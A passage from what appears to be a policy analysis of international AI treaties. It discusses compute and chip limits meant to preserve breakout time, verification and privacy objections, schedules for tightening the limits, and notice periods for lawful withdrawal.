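| September 2026 call | Whatever keeps breakout at two to three years | Two to three years if the estimate is right | Chips, permitted models and deleted weights |
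| Plan A | A shared, rising capability ceiling | About ten years before superintelligence, in the scenario | Chip locations, methods and capability |
| Dean and Larsen | Share of computing power for capability research | Slower progress, but almost no extra breakout time | Job logs and their classification |
| Finke | A training compute limit for five years | Four months' notice before a lawful exit | Compliance until the notice expires |

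The two-to-three-year target is the most clearly linked to the timing test, but it is the hardest to turn into numbers because it concerns an advance. The draft treaty sets the clearest numerical limits, but better methods would soon make them too loose. Negotiators could combine the approaches, using a target time to set the chip and training limits and job logs to check the declared sites.

### Objections to these limits

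The lack of an agreed way to measure dangerous AI is a reasonable objection to an agreement meant to prevent it. Finke accepts that there is no definition of capability levels that would hold up against developers trying to get around it. Governments would also disagree about which capabilities are valuable enough to leave unrestricted. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. They would limit computing power instead and test models trained within the limits, so that the parties could lower the limits if those models prove too capable.

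The draft also avoids arguments about intent by treating any unauthorised development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Inspectors need to prove only that the training run took place. A country could therefore face severe penalties for a fairly harmless model, while a more dangerous one trained with less computing power might be legal.

Breakout estimates can also look more precise than they are. Dividing a FLOP target by the chips' computing speed gives an exact number of days, even when the target could be wrong by a factor of ten. Writing "18 months" into a treaty would invite disputes over whether a party had violated it. Negotiators can avoid this by putting only countable limits in the treaty and using the time estimate to choose them. The JCPOA did this with centrifuges. Iran could comply with the limit of 5,060 whether the true breakout time was ten months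 or thirteen.

Secrecy is a harder problem because inspectors need access to valuable models, military sites and customers' data. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, how much intrusion a country will accept depends on how much it distrusts the others and which AI risks worry it. Scher and colleagues would let inspectors examine training code and data under supervision, but not remove storage devices. Sensitive sites could rely more on automated monitoring and less on foreign visitors, but this would give a government that wanted to cheat a reason to call its site sensitive.

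Harack thinks governments could, with serious effort, verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years, using hardware built only for this purpose. Such hardware could reveal less than general access would.

Monitoring could also expose ordinary users' secrets. The critique of *AI 2040* warns that Plan A would make nearly all AI use technically accessible to governments, at a time when most businesses and political campaigns would depend on AI. A member of the Plan A team replies that the plan would still work reasonably well if much more of this use were private. The critic doubts that governments would keep privacy protections once they had access, and nothing in the monitoring equipment would force them to.

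Strict limits would also reduce AI's benefits. The draft treaty would keep existing models running and allow exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. In their summary of an interview about Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox report the view that AI frozen at today's level would still transform the economy as much as the internet did, over about 20 years. That weakens the objection to a freeze, but not the objection to going below today's level, because businesses would lose tools they already use if the parties deleted their best models to gain time.

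### Tightening the limits

The parties may agree on suitable limits at signing and then refuse to lower them. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body can change the training and cluster limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change lasts 30 days, after which any member of the Executive Council can veto it and restore the old limit. A government on the council could therefore keep a loose limit that benefits it.

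The draft also requires a review conference every three years, though Scher and colleagues say it may need to meet more often. At the threefold annual rate, the computing power needed for a given capability falls 27-fold between conferences. At the faster pace that METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests, it would fall more than 500-fold. Reviews three years apart would come far too late to preserve the intended breakout time.

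Under an automatic schedule, limits would fall every year unless both sides agreed to stop the reductions, so one side's veto could no longer keep the limits loose. Under the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, a two-thirds majority of members can tighten existing controls for everyone, but that rule would be of little use in an agreement run by two countries.

If progress is threefold a year, preserving 18 months' warning of a 10²⁷ FLOP run would require lowering the ceiling on unmonitored chips from 53,000 to 18,000 after one year, 5,900 after two and 2,000 after three. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with around 10,000 H100-equivalents. Enforcing the ceiling would therefore require better detection by the second year. If restrictions on research slowed progress to 1.5-fold a year, the ceiling would still be about 16,000 after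 three years.

Some events should trigger a change before the next scheduled one. The September 2026 call proposes deleting a model if a better training method leaks, and reducing the number of chips any organisation may hold if someone releases a powerful open model. Inspectors could also run drills to measure their own detection time. If a drill showed they needed 15 months instead of 12, the first year's ceiling would fall from 53,000 to 45,000.

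These rules work only if the governments have a way to settle disagreements. The critique of *AI 2040* objects that Plan A has none. In one episode, American regulators want to ban a new training method that Chinese regulators consider safe, and the two presidents argue and threaten each other until they reach a deal. The Plan A team member replies that even this would be better than today's situation and invites proposals for a better procedure. An automatic schedule would settle some disputes in advance, but the governments would still need to decide whether a new method is dangerous.

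Raising the limits should be harder than lowering them, because the parties can't take back a model that others have already copied. Finke proposes setting up an organisation at the start to write the conditions for relaxing the agreement. These conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and serious harm to society. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions after five years, they could use the two-year extension or let the agreement end.

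A known end date creates a breakout risk. Finke points out that companies that expect the limits to expire can hire staff, stockpile chips and prepare a training run in the last year. The parties might need stricter limits on chips and preparation just before the end than at the beginning.

### Leaving lawfully

A country may be able to break out legally by withdrawing from the agreement, which arms control treaties usually allow. New START required three months' notice, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty six months, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 two years. Finke's four months would be shorter than the notice periods in most of the 86 agreements in a study that Finke cites.

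Four months' notice is enough only if the withdrawing country keeps to the limits until it leaves. The notice period then adds to the breakout time, and the other members can use it to prepare. In the earlier comparison, Google could finish a 10²⁷ FLOP run in 18 days, so the others would have about four and a half months between its government's notice and the end of the run. If a rival needed five months to build a similar model and could start work on the day of the notice, it would finish about two weeks after Google. If the rival also had to give four months' notice before training, it would finish more than four months behind.

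Scher and colleagues would require a country to give 12 months' notice of withdrawal and to hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment before it left. It would then have to rebuild its chip supply, which could lengthen its breakout time from days to years. Scher and colleagues know of no close precedent for such a condition, and a country determined to leave might refuse. After it withdrew, other governments could still use sabotage or force against it if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.
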